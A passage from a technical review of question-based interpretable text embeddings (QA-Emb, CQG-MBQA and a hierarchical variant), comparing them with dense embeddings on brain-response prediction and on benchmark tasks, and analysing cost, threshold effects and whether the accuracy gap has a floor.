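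According to the abstract, 35 questions nevertheless outperform existing baselines in both kinds of data, and Microsoft's project page says they outperform "even black-box models". In his *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues* (2026), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase instead describes QA-35 as "on par" with the baselines, though easier to interpret. Which description fits depends on the comparison. Nastase's review is favourable overall, and he predicts that none of his technical points will change the results dramatically.

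| Comparison | Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, average of eight listeners, all stories | QA-35 ahead of LLaMA by 12.0% | outperforms |
| fMRI, five training stories | QA-35 ahead by 43% | outperforms when data are scarce |
| fMRI, S03 alone | LLaMA clearly ahead | falls short |
| fMRI, S02 alone, fitted to all voxels | QA-35's lead disappears | on par |
| ECoG, questions with sound features | about level with GPT-2 XL at many lags | on par |
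| ECoG, questions alone | among the weakest models | falls short |

The rows for single listeners and for the questions alone on ECoG rely on Nastase's reading of the manuscript's plots and brain maps. They agree with the first paper, where LLaMA was also strongest for S03. Averaging over listeners hides the differences between them, and "on par" describes the fMRI evidence better than "outperforms". For ECoG, even "on par" is accurate only when the sound features are included.

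Some of Nastase's objections concern choices that could make the gap look smaller than it is. One is the reduction to 100 principal components, which limits the predicted brain activity to combinations of those 100 patterns, whatever the embedding. If a dense embedding could predict finer differences between voxels, this method would not measure that advantage. To answer this objection, Singh and colleagues would need to report how much of the voxels' variance the components keep, or fit the voxels directly.

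The comparison also limited LLaMA to the same ten words that the questions were asked about. This is a reasonable way to compare two descriptions of a short text, but a listener remembers more than ten words, and LLaMA could use a longer passage. Nastase doubts that more context would help much, but the gap was still measured against a dense embedding whose context was deliberately restricted.

The test recordings may also favour simple models. They average a listener's responses over five or ten hearings of the same story, which reduces noise but could obscure responses to surprise and to the effort of working out what is happening. Nastase asks for scores on the first hearing only. These would be lower for every model, and the models' ranking might change.

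The 43% lead may be too high, because Singh and colleagues appear to have chosen the 35 questions using the full training set before testing them with small training sets. Someone with only five stories would have to choose the questions using those five, and would probably choose worse ones. The percentage also makes the effect look larger than it is. Nastase estimates from the plot that the correlation rises from about 0.015 to about 0.025. These values are so low that reading the first as 0.0175 changes the lead from 67% to 43%.

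### Noisy recordings and wide embeddings

Noise in the test recordings hides differences between embeddings. Suppose a recording $y$ is the sum of a response $s$ to the story and noise that is independent of the story, and that $s$ makes up a share $\rho$ of the variance. A prediction $\hat y$ then has the correlation

$$r(\hat y, y) = \sqrt{\rho}\; r(\hat y, s).$$

If $\rho$ is 4% and the predictions of two embeddings correlate 0.6 and 0.7 with the true response, the embeddings score 0.12 and 0.14, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. The ratio between the two scores stays the same, so for a single voxel a percentage difference is more informative than a raw difference. But the percentage becomes unreliable when both scores are close to zero, as with five training stories.

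Noise in the training recordings does alter the ratio, because it hurts wide embeddings more. Every weight the model fits picks up some noise, and the errors add up. For ordinary least squares with $n$ independent, normally distributed examples and $p$ features, the expected squared error on new data is about

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error that would remain with unlimited training data.

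Suppose an embedding with 35 questions and eight lags (280 features) could explain 3% of the variance with unlimited data. With $n$ = 27,449, as in the brain data, estimating the weights lowers this by 1 percentage point, to 2%. An embedding with 2,800 features that could explain 5% loses almost 11 points, so it does worse than predicting the average response every time, even though it has more information about the brain.

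Ridge regression, which the real models use, avoids such a collapse, but its penalty also shrinks the useful weights, so a wide embedding still loses some accuracy because of its width. LLaMA-3 8B represents a text by 4,096 numbers. That gives 16,384 features with four lags and 32,768 with eight, which is more than the number of time points in the training data.

Benara and colleagues' results with different numbers of lags fit this explanation. Going from four lags to twelve triples the number of features while the text stays the same. Averaged over the listeners, performance falls from 0.095 to 0.092 for Eng1000, from 0.111 to 0.106 for BERT, which has 768 numbers per text, and from 0.114 to 0.097 for the mean of the 15 LLaMA layers. Nearly all of LLaMA's decline comes from S01 and S02. For S01, whose responses are the hardest to predict, its mean drops by a third, from 0.078 to 0.051.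 For S03 it stays almost constant, at 0.146 and 0.148. If noise and width explain the decline, S03 gives the fairest view of what the dense embedding contains, and for S03 it predicts better than the questions. Three listeners are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

QA-35's growing lead with fewer training stories also fits this explanation, though the lead comes partly from how Singh and colleagues chose the questions. To separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of using readable questions, Nastase proposes selecting 35 dimensions from the LLaMA embedding by the same procedure and on the same full training set. If these dimensions did as well as the 35 questions in small samples, the advantage would come from having only 35 features rather than from using questions.

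### What a small gap says about the dense embedding

A dense embedding can contain everything the questions capture and still predict brain responses less accurately. LLaMA-3 both answers QA-Emb's questions and supplies one of the dense embeddings. When it answers a question, it processes the text and the question together, so the relevant property is extracted before the linear model is fitted. The dense embedding is computed from the text alone, and the linear model has to learn from noisy recordings which combination of its 4,096 numbers is relevant. The questions also add knowledge from outside the brain data, because they draw on prior information from GPT-4 and the researchers about which properties might matter.

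The small gap shows that a few dozen readable properties account for much of what a linear model can learn about these fMRI signals from the dense embedding. It doesn't show that the dense embedding encodes little else, because a phenomenon with no visible effect on a noisy fMRI signal cannot change the score, whether or not the questions cover it. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models predict brain responses because they capture a wide variety of linguistic phenomena. That would help explain why a varied list of questions works well, since it covers many of the same phenomena one by one.

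One way to look for missing information is to fit both embeddings together, with a separate ridge penalty for each, and check whether they predict better than the questions alone. Nastase was surprised that the manuscript did not include this test. An improvement would show that the dense embedding adds predictive information the 35 questions lack, even if it scored lower on its own. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because noise could again hide the contribution.

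The ECoG results suggest that the 35 questions miss something. The ECoG experiment had only half an hour of listening, so it provided less training data than the main fMRI experiment. That should have favoured a short list of questions, yet the 35 questions alone did badly. According to Nastase, adding the sound features improved their predictions considerably but improved LLaMA's only slightly. LLaMA's dense embedding may therefore already carry some of the information in the sound features, perhaps because a word's identity partly determines how it sounds. These results don't establish a minimum number of questions, because Singh and colleagues chose the 35 for fMRI, a much slower signal. A list chosen for ECoG might include questions about the form and sound of words that this one leaves out.

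## General-purpose text embeddings from thousands of questions

Twenty-nine questions may be enough to predict one kind of signal, but a general-purpose embedding has to work for search, clustering and similarity on any subject, often without fitting. CQG-MBQA, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025, uses 9,614 questions. It is named after its two stages, contrastive question generation and multi-task binary question answering.

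### How CQG-MBQA generates its questions

Sun and colleagues start from MEDI2, a varied collection of 6.8 million texts. A dense encoder called AnglE turns each text into a vector, and k-means groups the vectors into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, they give GPT-4o-mini 42 texts: six from the cluster, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from the rest. They prompt it to write ten questions whose answer is yes for all six texts from the cluster and no for the other 36.

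The texts from neighbouring clusters lead the model to write specific questions. In the paper's toy example, the target cluster contains whales and dolphins, and other clusters contain sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes. A question about echolocation picks out only the whales and dolphins, and it remains useful for animals outside the example, such as bats. The prompt discourages "and" and "or" because in early trials the model tended to join two easy conditions instead of finding a deeper difference.

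This gives about 50,000 candidates, some of which don't separate the texts as intended or nearly repeat one another. To test a candidate, Sun and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini answer it for five texts from its own cluster and five from elsewhere (three from nearby clusters and two from distant ones). The quality of question $q$ is the difference between the two yes-rates:

$$\text{quality}(q) = \frac{\text{yeses inside the cluster}}{5} - \frac{\text{yeses outside the cluster}}{5}.$$

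A question with five yeses inside the cluster and one outside scores 0.8. A question that gets a yes for every text scores 0, since it doesn't distinguish the cluster from other texts. With only ten texts, the measure is coarse. If the true yes-rates are 80% inside and 20% outside, the quality averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so chance often determines which of a cluster's ten questions ranks highest.

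Sun and colleagues keep at most the four best questions per cluster. To remove near-duplicates, they also drop any question whose dense embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of a question they have already kept. This leaves the 9,614 questions. Writing and testing the candidates cost $4.44 in total.

GPT-4o-mini provides the training data for the answering model by answering each question for 1,000 texts, half of them from the question's own cluster. The small classifiers, one per question, then learn to predict those answers from the text's AnglE vector. Training doesn't change AnglE's weights, so all the classifiers can use the same vector and AnglE has to process each text only once. Because no is a much more common answer than yes, training weights each yes about 7.5 times as heavily as each no. On new texts, the classifiers match 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but GPT-4o-mini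 answers no in about a quarter of the cases where they answer yes.

### Scores with the full list

CQG-MBQA computes all its answers from AnglE's vectors, so AnglE is an informative dense embedding to compare it with. The scores below are from 2024, except those for classification and reranking, which Sun and colleagues added in the 2025 conference version.

| Task | Datasets | CQG-MBQA | AnglE | Gap |
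|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 7 | 77.60 | 85.93 | 8.33 |
| Clustering | 7 | 35.48 | 42.11 | 6.63 |
| Retrieval | 7 | 30.30 | 60.00 | 29.70 |
| Classification (fitted weights) | 12 | 70.67 | 75.58 | 4.91 |
| Reranking | 4 | 54.87 | 59.88 | 5.01 |

Each task has its own measure, with a maximum of 100. The similarity score is the rank correlation between the cosine similarities and human ratings. The clustering score measures how well the groups match known categories, and the retrieval score is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. Points on different measures are not equivalent, but CQG-MBQA clearly falls furthest behind AnglE on retrieval, where it gets half of AnglE's score, compared with 90% on similarity.

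CQG-MBQA also trails BM25, which scores 47.97 in retrieval. BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so it is also readable. The retrieval scores differ in the conference version because the results on a collection of news articles changed, but the order is the same: 59.80 for AnglE, 48.03 for BM25 and 32.78 for CQG-MBQA.

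Benara and colleagues had found a similar weakness with 2,000 questions in a small search test. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the right document, averaged over queries. The questions scored 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25, a word-matching method. Combining the two gave 0.80, so the questions added a little that word matching missed.

On two of the specialised collections in Sun and colleagues' retrieval test, CQG-MBQA scores lower than a plain embedding with one dimension per word piece. On NFCorpus, which consists of medical texts, CQG-MBQA scores 9.74, the word-piece embedding 21.51 and AnglE 38.65. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, CQG-MBQA scores 32.80 and the word-piece embedding 47.36. These results suggest that the questions miss specific terms. A medical query may name a particular nutrient or gene, and a general list probably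 has no question about it, whereas word matching picks it up.

The number of competing texts seems to matter too. The gap is only five points in reranking, which means putting a short list of candidates in order. On the two tests built from SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, CQG-MBQA scores 81.72 against 87.49 when reranking candidates, but 8.67 against 22.98 when searching the collection.

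A few suitable questions can be enough for classification. CQG-MBQA matches AnglE on film reviews (92.80 against 92.78) and is slightly ahead at classifying product reviews as positive or negative (93.66 against 92.84), but it is ten points behind on toxic comments.

### Cutting the vector shorter

Sun and colleagues test how the number of questions affects these results by shortening the finished vector and recomputing the scores. The similarity score rises with $m$ and levels off at about 3,000 questions. Cognitive load, the number of "yes" answers two texts share, keeps rising.

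They ran this test only on the seven sentence-similarity datasets. For clustering, retrieval, classification and reranking, they report results only for the full-length vector. Their paper therefore has no accuracy curve for the task with by far the widest gap, and the figure of 3,000 questions may not hold for it.

Even for similarity, levelling off says less about questions in general than it may seem to. Suppose the list is in random order. For any pair of texts, a share $p$ of all $N$ questions gets a yes in both, and the first $m$ questions provide an estimate of that share. Its relative standard error is

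$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{mp}\cdot\frac{N-m}{N-1}}.$$

CQG-MBQA has $N$ = 9,614, and an average pair shares 449 yes answers, so $p$ is about 4.7%. The error is 26% with 300 questions, 14% with 1,000 and 7% with 3,000. Once the error is small compared with the real differences between pairs, adding questions from the same list hardly changes which pairs rank as most similar, so the curve flattens whether the full list is excellent or poor.

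Sun and colleagues don't describe shuffling the list before they cut it, so the order of the questions may also affect the curve. When two questions are near-duplicates, their filter drops the later one. A general question such as "Is the article intended for educational purposes?" could come up for many clusters, and only its earliest version would survive. If the vector kept that order, broad questions would be more concentrated near the beginning than the end. The curve could then level off sooner than it would for random selections.

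Cutting the vector also leaves the design of the questions unchanged. Every question comes from a procedure with 5,000 small clusters, which suits a list of thousands. Someone who wanted only 500 questions could use fewer, larger clusters and might well score higher than the first 500 questions on this list, so the measured curve probably understates how well short lists can do. The curve also doesn't measure what a longer list would add. A 2026 reimplementation by Oda and colleagues kept 16,419 questions and reached a slightly higher similarity score of 79.28, but it also trained its classifiers differently.

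### A different way of writing the questions

For comparison, Sun and colleagues generated a second list of questions with QA-Emb's method. They adapted the most general of its six prompts and ran it 5,000 times, each time with 42 texts from random parts of MEDI2. After removing duplicates, they had 10,654 questions, 1,040 more than CQG-MBQA. They trained classifiers for these questions in the same way, on the same frozen encoder.

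The longer list scores 65.20 on similarity, compared with 77.60 for CQG-MBQA and 62.74 for GloVe, an older method that averages fixed word vectors. The QA-Emb questions also score lower than CQG-MBQA in clustering (29.02 against 35.48) and, in the 2024 results, in retrieval (17.03 against 30.30).

Sun and colleagues then shortened this second list by grouping similar questions and having a language model choose the best ones from each group, rather than by cutting. This gives exact numbers for an accuracy curve.

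| QA-Emb questions | Similarity score | Cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| 870 | 63.71 | 128 |
| 1,938 | 64.50 | 277 |
| 2,961 | 65.07 | 418 |
| 5,127 | 65.12 | 717 |
| 10,654 | 65.20 | 1,467 |

From 2,961 questions onwards, the score gains 0.13 points and stays about 21 points behind AnglE, while the load more than triples. CQG-MBQA recovers more than 12 of those points with a shorter list and the same encoder, so the plateau comes from how these questions are written. A better list could likewise score above a plateau in CQG-MBQA's own curve.

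Besides how GPT-4o-mini came up with the questions, the two lists differ in how strictly Sun and colleagues removed duplicates. For the QA-Emb list, they raised the cosine similarity limit from 0.8 to 0.925, so more near-duplicates remained. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the prompt for shortening the list included an instruction to avoid redundancy, and removing nearly three quarters of the questions barely changed the score.

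Sun and colleagues removed parts of CQG-MBQA one at a time to find out which ones matter. The similarity score fell to 76.01 without the quality test, and to 76.57 when the prompt contained no texts from outside the cluster. Leaving out only the nearby texts or only the distant ones gave scores of 75.26 and 76.26, but the paper's table and discussion are inconsistent about which score is which. All four versions still score at least ten points above the QA-Emb list. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from writing questions about one group of similar texts at a time, instead of about a random mixture.

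Questions about a random mixture of texts tend to be generic, and many of them get a yes for a large share of texts. Two texts share a yes on 13.8% of the QA-Emb questions, compared with 4.7% for CQG-MBQA. Such questions can distort cosine similarity. Suppose two texts have 50 yeses each and share 20, so their similarity is 0.4, while another two have 200 each and share 100, so theirs is 0.5. Adding 300 questions that get a yes for every text raises the similarities to 320/350, or 0.91, and 400/500, or 0.80. The first pair is now the more similar one, although the new questions carry no information.

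A fitted model would avoid this problem, since a column of ones only shifts its constant term. That may be why the QA-Emb questions do relatively better in classification, where they score 64.98 and CQG-MBQA scores 70.67. It may also partly explain why QA-Emb's method worked well for brain responses, where ridge regression could give generic questions little weight.

Later work on medical texts also found that a shorter list can do better. Tang and colleagues gave the language model a list of the medical concepts found in each cluster and got 8,855 questions. With trained classifiers, these scored 43.61 in medical clustering and 32.15 in medical retrieval, compared with 41.07 and 26.40 for CQG-MBQA. They also used a medical encoder and a medical corpus, so the wording of the questions can't explain all of the improvement. The encoder alone can make a large difference. When Sun and colleagues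 replaced AnglE with two other encoders of similar size, CQG-MBQA's similarity score dropped to 72.18 and 70.39.

### The cost of adding questions

Sun and colleagues estimated that embedding the 8.8 million passages of the MS MARCO search collection with 10,000 questions would cost $244,551 at 2024 prices.

| Questions | GPT-4o-mini answers | Trained classifiers answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $48,859 | $13 |
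| 4,000 | $97,792 | $20 |
| 6,000 | $146,725 | $27 |
| 8,000 | $195,570 | $34 |
| 10,000 | $244,551 | $41 |

With the language model, the calculation puts 20 questions in each prompt. For $N$ passages and a cost of $c$ per prompt, the total is

$$\text{cost}(m) = N \times \frac{m}{20} \times c.$$

Asking ten thousand questions takes 500 prompts per passage, or 4.4 billion prompts in all, at about $0.00006 each. Every extra question adds roughly $24. Benara and colleagues point out that a model can process a passage once and reuse the stored result for each question. This would lower $c$, but the total cost would still grow in proportion to $m$.

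The classifiers' cost also rises linearly with the number of questions, but each extra question adds only about a third of a cent. At 10,000 questions, $31 of the $41 total pays for the GPT-4o-mini answers used in training. The rest goes to renting an old graphics card for 36 hours of training and 90 hours of embedding. Embedding with 2,000 questions takes 48 hours, so five times as many questions take less than twice as long, because AnglE processes each passage once in either case. The training answers are a one-off expense, so embedding a second collection of the same size would cost only about $7.

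The work grows linearly with the number of questions because every question has to be answered for every passage, and a predictable answer takes as much work as any other. The effect of a new question on accuracy depends on what its answer adds to the earlier ones. As a list from one source gets longer, more of its new questions overlap with earlier ones, and the cosine is already close to its final value.

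Lengthening the QA-Emb list from 2,961 to 10,654 questions raised its similarity score by 0.13 points. For a collection the size of MS MARCO, answering those 7,693 extra questions would cost about $188,000 with GPT-4o-mini and about $27 with the classifiers. Few users would pay the GPT-4o-mini price for that gain in similarity scores. With the classifiers, the cost hardly matters, and the stronger reason to stop near 3,000 questions is that a person has to read hundreds more shared yes answers to understand one comparison. The extra questions might help search more, but without scores for shorter lists on MS MARCO, there is no way to tell how much accuracy each additional dollar adds there.

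## Accuracy at four sizes of a question hierarchy

Oda and colleagues wrote four separate lists of questions, each about four times as long as the one before, rather than shortening one finished list. They scored all four on sentence similarity, clustering and retrieval, so their results show how retrieval accuracy changes with the number of questions, which the original evaluation of CQG-MBQA did not.

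### Building the four lists

The lists come from the same 6.8 million texts as CQG-MBQA's questions. Oda and colleagues use k-means to group the texts into 40 clusters. They then split each cluster into five and repeat the split twice, which gives 200, 1,000 and 4,996 clusters. The last number is below 5,000 because a few clusters contain fewer than five texts. An average cluster has 170,000 texts at level 1 and about 1,400 at level 4.

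GPT-4o-mini writes ten questions per cluster with the contrastive method of CQG-MBQA. Questions have to be broad to fit a cluster of 170,000 texts but can be specific for one of 1,400. The prompts for large clusters contain more example texts (84 at level 1, 42 at level 4), because a few examples might cover only a small part of a large cluster. A filter then removes near-duplicate questions.

| Level | Clusters | Questions written | Questions kept | Share kept |
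|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 400 | about 210 (estimate) | about 54% |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 861 | 43% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,462 | 35% |
| 4 | 4,996 | 49,960 | 13,914 | 28% |

The count for level 1 is an extrapolation. The share of questions that pass the filter falls by about a fifth from level 2 to level 3, and again from level 3 to level 4. The same pattern would leave roughly 210 of the first 400 questions.

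The hierarchy also shortens the explanations people read. Oda and colleagues link each question to a broader "parent" from the level above. They turn both into statements and use a language-inference model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, to pick the parent that the specific statement most probably implies. To explain why two texts count as similar, they replace each shared yes with its parent and list each parent only once. In their example, two texts about blood pressure both get a yes on four of the questions shown, and these reduce to two parents. This lowers the cognitive load without changing the vectors, so accuracy stays the same.

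But the shorter explanation is less reliable. For many pairs of levels, the inference model gives a probability above 50% for only a little over two thirds of the links. One of the four questions is whether the information has "a clinical or educational context", and its parent is apparently whether the article discusses physical or anatomical concepts. A history lesson has an educational context but need not mention anatomy. The method doesn't check whether the answering model would also answer yes to the parent.

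### Scores and gaps

The scores below use a threshold of 0.5 for a yes.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | AnglE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (7 datasets) | 66.94 | 74.28 | 78.77 | 79.27 | 85.93 |
| Clustering (7 datasets) | 26.27 | 32.61 | 36.93 | 38.04 | 42.11 |
| Retrieval (6 datasets) | 6.39 | 16.71 | 27.29 | 31.62 | 56.19 |

AnglE is both the dense embedding in this comparison and the source of the answers. Oda and colleagues compute every answer from the vectors of an encoder called UAE-Large-V1, which its developer, WhereIsAI, lists in its AnglE series. They take their AnglE scores from Sun and colleagues, who report using the same model. Each classifier reduces the 1,024 numbers of an AnglE vector to eight and then to one probability. The gap therefore measures how much accuracy is lost in converting AnglE's vectors to yes/no answers.

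For similarity, the gap is 85.93 − 74.28 = 11.65 points at level 2 and 7.16 points at level 3, so going from level 2 to level 3 closes 4.49 points, or 39% of the gap. Oda and colleagues report the scores but don't calculate how much of the gap each step closes.

| Task | Gap at level 2 | Gap at level 3 | Gap at level 4 | Closed from 2 to 3 | Closed from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 11.65 | 7.16 | 6.66 | 39% | 7% |
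| Clustering | 9.50 | 5.18 | 4.07 | 45% | 21% |
| Retrieval | 39.48 | 28.90 | 24.57 | 27% | 15% |

Both steps quadruple the number of questions, but the second closes a much smaller share of the gap on every task. The slowdown is sharpest for similarity, where the score rises from level 3 to level 4 by an average of 0.50 points over seven datasets, with a standard error of about 0.3. On one of those datasets, it falls by 1.09 points. The slowdown agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that similarity levels off at around 3,000 questions, even though they shortened one list and Oda and colleagues wrote a new list for each size.

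Oda and colleagues conclude that level 3 offers the best balance between accuracy and cognitive load. That is reasonable for similarity and clustering, but at least at this threshold, moving to level 4 still raises the retrieval score by 4.33 points, or about a sixth.

The retrieval average combines collections that behave very differently.

| Collection | Gap at level 2 | Gap at level 3 | Gap at level 4 | Closed from 2 to 4 |
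|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (counter-arguments) | 30.5 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 64% |
| MS MARCO (web questions) | 52.1 | 28.6 | 20.8 | 60% |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 17.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 40% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 39.2 | 29.7 | 26.2 | 33% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 64.5 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 25% |
| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 33.2 | 31.6 | 30.3 | 9% |

Using sixteen times as many questions closes almost two thirds of the gap on ArguAna but hardly any of it on NFCorpus. CQG-MBQA also did badly on NFCorpus, probably because it has few questions about specific medical terms. Splitting a general corpus into smaller clusters evidently doesn't produce such questions, at least up to 5,000 clusters.

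Level 1, the shortest list, has at most 400 questions but scores 66.94 on similarity, above the 65.20 of the 10,654 questions that Sun and colleagues generated with QA-Emb's general prompt. On retrieval, level 1 scores 6.39 and the long list 17.18 on the same six collections. A few hundred well-chosen broad questions are enough to judge roughly how similar two sentences are, but not to pick one passage out of thousands about the same subject.

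### Fitting a floor

A simple formula for a gap that shrinks towards a floor is

$$G(m) = F + a\,m^{-b},$$

where $F$ is the floor and $a\,m^{-b}$ is the part of the gap that more questions would remove. The calculation below applies it to levels 2 to 4. It is not in Oda and colleagues' paper.

The steps from level 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 multiply the number of questions by almost the same factor, $r \approx 4.02$. Each step therefore multiplies the removable part of the gap by the same number, $q = r^{-b}$. The floor cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the next, which leaves

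$$q = \frac{G_3 - G_4}{G_2 - G_3}.$$

If the pattern continued, the next step would remove $q$ times as many points as the last one, the step after that $q^2$ times as many, and so on. These future gains add up to $(G_3 - G_4)\,q/(1-q)$, so

$$F = G_4 - (G_3 - G_4)\,\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad b = -\frac{\ln q}{\ln r}.$$

For similarity, $q$ = 0.50/4.49 = 0.111. All future steps together would remove 0.50 × 0.111/0.889 = 0.06 points, so the floor is 6.66 − 0.06 = 6.60.

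| Task | Points removed, 2 to 3 | Points removed, 3 to 4 | $q$ | $b$ | Implied floor $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 4.49 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.58 | 6.6 |
| Clustering | 4.32 | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 3.7 |
| Retrieval | 10.58 | 4.33 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 21.6 |

The formula has three parameters and is fitted to three data points, so it passes through all of them whether or not it is the right one. The fit therefore cannot test the formula, and a positive $F$ does not prove that a floor exists. If the formula is right, more questions of this kind would never bring retrieval within 21 points of AnglE.

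A different formula goes through the same retrieval gaps without any floor:

$$G(m) = 65.4\,(m - 728)^{-0.103}.$$

This formula matches all three to within a tenth of a point and falls to zero, though extremely slowly. At a million questions it predicts a gap of about 16 points, compared with about 22 for the formula with a floor. There is no reason to believe in the number 728, but the data from levels 2 to 4 don't rule the formula out.

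The implied floor is also sensitive to small errors. A retrieval score one point higher at level 4 would lower the floor from 21.6 to 18.2, and a score three points higher would lower it to 5.0. Oda and colleagues' reimplementation of CQG-MBQA gives a rough idea of how large such errors are. It uses the same settings as level 4 but clusters the texts in one step, and it scores 0.7 points lower on retrieval. On single collections the difference reaches two points.

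Level 1 is a fourth point that was not used to fit the curves, so it can test them. With an estimated 210 to 215 questions at this level, the curves predict gaps of about 52 points for similarity, 26 for clustering and 65 for retrieval. The actual gaps are 19, 16 and 50, and a retrieval gap of 65 is impossible because AnglE scores only 56. This check depends on the estimated number of questions. If the filter had removed none of the 400 questions, the predictions for clustering and retrieval would be about right, but the similarity prediction would still be more than four points too high.

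Repeating the calculation one level earlier shows how unreliable the extrapolation is. Levels 1 to 3, starting from 214 questions at level 1, imply a floor of 0.1 points for the similarity gap and −4.1 for the clustering gap, which would mean that the questions eventually overtake AnglE on clustering. The calculation gives no floor for retrieval, because the gap shrank slightly more in the second step than in the first. These three levels alone might have suggested that all three gaps would eventually close.

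Researchers who study how error falls as training data grows often use the same formula, a power law plus a constant, and have the same difficulty estimating the constant, which is the error predicted for unlimited data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that this formula often fits well, though not always better than the alternatives. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) drew four noisy points a hundred times and fitted a curve each time. The estimated error was stable within the measured range but varied widely for unlimited data. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits the formula's three parameters to seven points per curve, which at least leaves enough points to reveal a bad fit.

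A difference in how the two embeddings were tested could also be mistaken for a limit on how much adding questions can narrow the gap between them. AnglE's *Quick Start* guide recommends adding a prompt to search queries but not to passages. Oda and colleagues don't mention using this prompt when they encode texts with AnglE to compute answers. The AnglE scores they compare against come from Sun and colleagues, who took most of them from MTEB's public leaderboard. If the leaderboard run used the prompt and Oda and colleagues did not, part of the retrieval gap comes from the missing prompt, and adding questions would not remove that part.

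### More questions or narrower questions

Level 4's questions are both more numerous and more specific than level 2's, and either difference could explain its higher scores. To separate the two, Oda and colleagues randomly sample questions from the deeper levels to match the number in a shallower one. For example, they compare the similarity scores of 861 random questions from level 4 with those of the 861 questions in level 2 at different thresholds.

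At a threshold of 0.3, broad and specific questions do about equally well. Being specific therefore gives questions no advantage in this test, and level 4's higher similarity score comes from having more questions. At 0.7, broad questions tend to do better, especially when there are few questions.

This is probably because strict thresholds leave narrow questions with almost no yeses. Suppose a text gets a yes on 10% of broad questions and 2% of narrow ones. With 861 questions in each list, that is about 86 yeses on the broad list and 17 on the narrow one. If a stricter threshold cuts the rates to 5% and 0.4%, the text still has 43 yeses on the broad list but only three or four on the narrow one. Many pairs of texts then share no yeses on the narrow list, so their cosine similarity is zero whether they are somewhat related or unrelated. The broad list still has enough yeses to rank the pairs.

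At a strict threshold, narrower questions make a short list less accurate. The hierarchy avoids this by giving short lists broad questions. A curve made by randomly removing questions from level 4 would start lower than the curve across levels and rise more steeply to the same end point. It would overstate the value of additional questions to someone who can rewrite the list at each size.

Oda and colleagues write in their abstract that shallower questions tend to perform better when only a few are available. For similarity, their comparison supports this mainly at high thresholds, but a user who wants the highest accuracy would choose a lower threshold.

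The control also works in only one direction, because Oda and colleagues can reduce level 4 to the size of level 2 but have no list of 13,914 broad questions to compare with level 4. Such a list might do just as well, or its questions might stop adding new broad distinctions long before it reached that length. The 10,654 generic questions from QA-Emb's prompt are weak evidence for the second outcome. Their similarity score barely rose after the first few thousand, but the prompt did not contrast one group of texts with another.

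### The threshold for a yes

Accuracy peaks at a threshold of about 0.3 on all three tasks and gradually declines above it. The scores in the tables use 0.5, so they understate the accuracy that the same questions and classifiers can reach. AnglE's score doesn't depend on the threshold, so any accuracy gained by lowering the threshold narrows the gap by the same amount. The implied floors would also shift, perhaps by different amounts on each task, because changing the threshold may not help all four lists equally.

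A lower threshold makes the vector harder to trust and increases the cognitive load. At 0.3, an answer counts as a yes even if the classifier gives it only a 35% chance of being one, and a person who reads the text may well disagree. Oda and colleagues point out this risk. Accuracy is highest at a threshold where some of the recorded yeses have a probability below 50% according to the classifier.

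The same threshold can mean different things in different studies. Sun and colleagues train their classifiers with extra weight on each yes, by a factor of $w \approx 7.5$. If a question truly has a probability $p$ of a yes, a classifier trained in this way learns to output

$$s = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

instead of $p$. The output reaches 0.5 when $wp = 1 - p$, so when $p = 1/(1+w)$, or about 12%. Their threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts a yes that GPT-4o-mini would give only about one time in eight. Oda and colleagues' description of the training mentions no such weighting. If they left it out, their 0.5 is a much stricter rule than Sun and colleagues', and a curve that combined the two studies at "threshold 0.5" would mix two different definitions of a yes.

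Tang and colleagues found an even larger effect in medical retrieval, where they kept the same 8,855 questions and changed only how they chose which embedding entries to set to 1. Choosing them with trained classifiers gave a score of 32.15. Choosing the entries for the 256 questions closest to the text raised the score to 38.03, and also avoiding questions too similar to those already chosen raised it to 41.10. Their medical encoder scored 49.37 on its own, so the gap between the question-based embeddings and the encoder shrank from 17.2 points to 8.3.

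The scores also depended on the number of ones per text. Among the values tested, from 8 to 1,024, scores typically peaked at 128 or 256, then levelled off or fell slightly as the additional ones went to overlapping questions. A different rule for filling in the vector could therefore still shrink a gap that had stopped shrinking as questions were added, so a floor fitted to one accuracy curve applies only to the rule used for that curve.

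## Random words and random concepts as a control

Accuracy can rise with the number of questions even if the questions are meaningless. The classifiers in CQG-MBQA and in Oda and colleagues' hierarchy compute their answers from AnglE's dense vectors, so every answer may contain a little information from the dense embedding, whatever the question is about. One way to measure this effect is to replace the questions with random ones and test again how accuracy changes with their number.

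### Classifying birds with nonsense phrases

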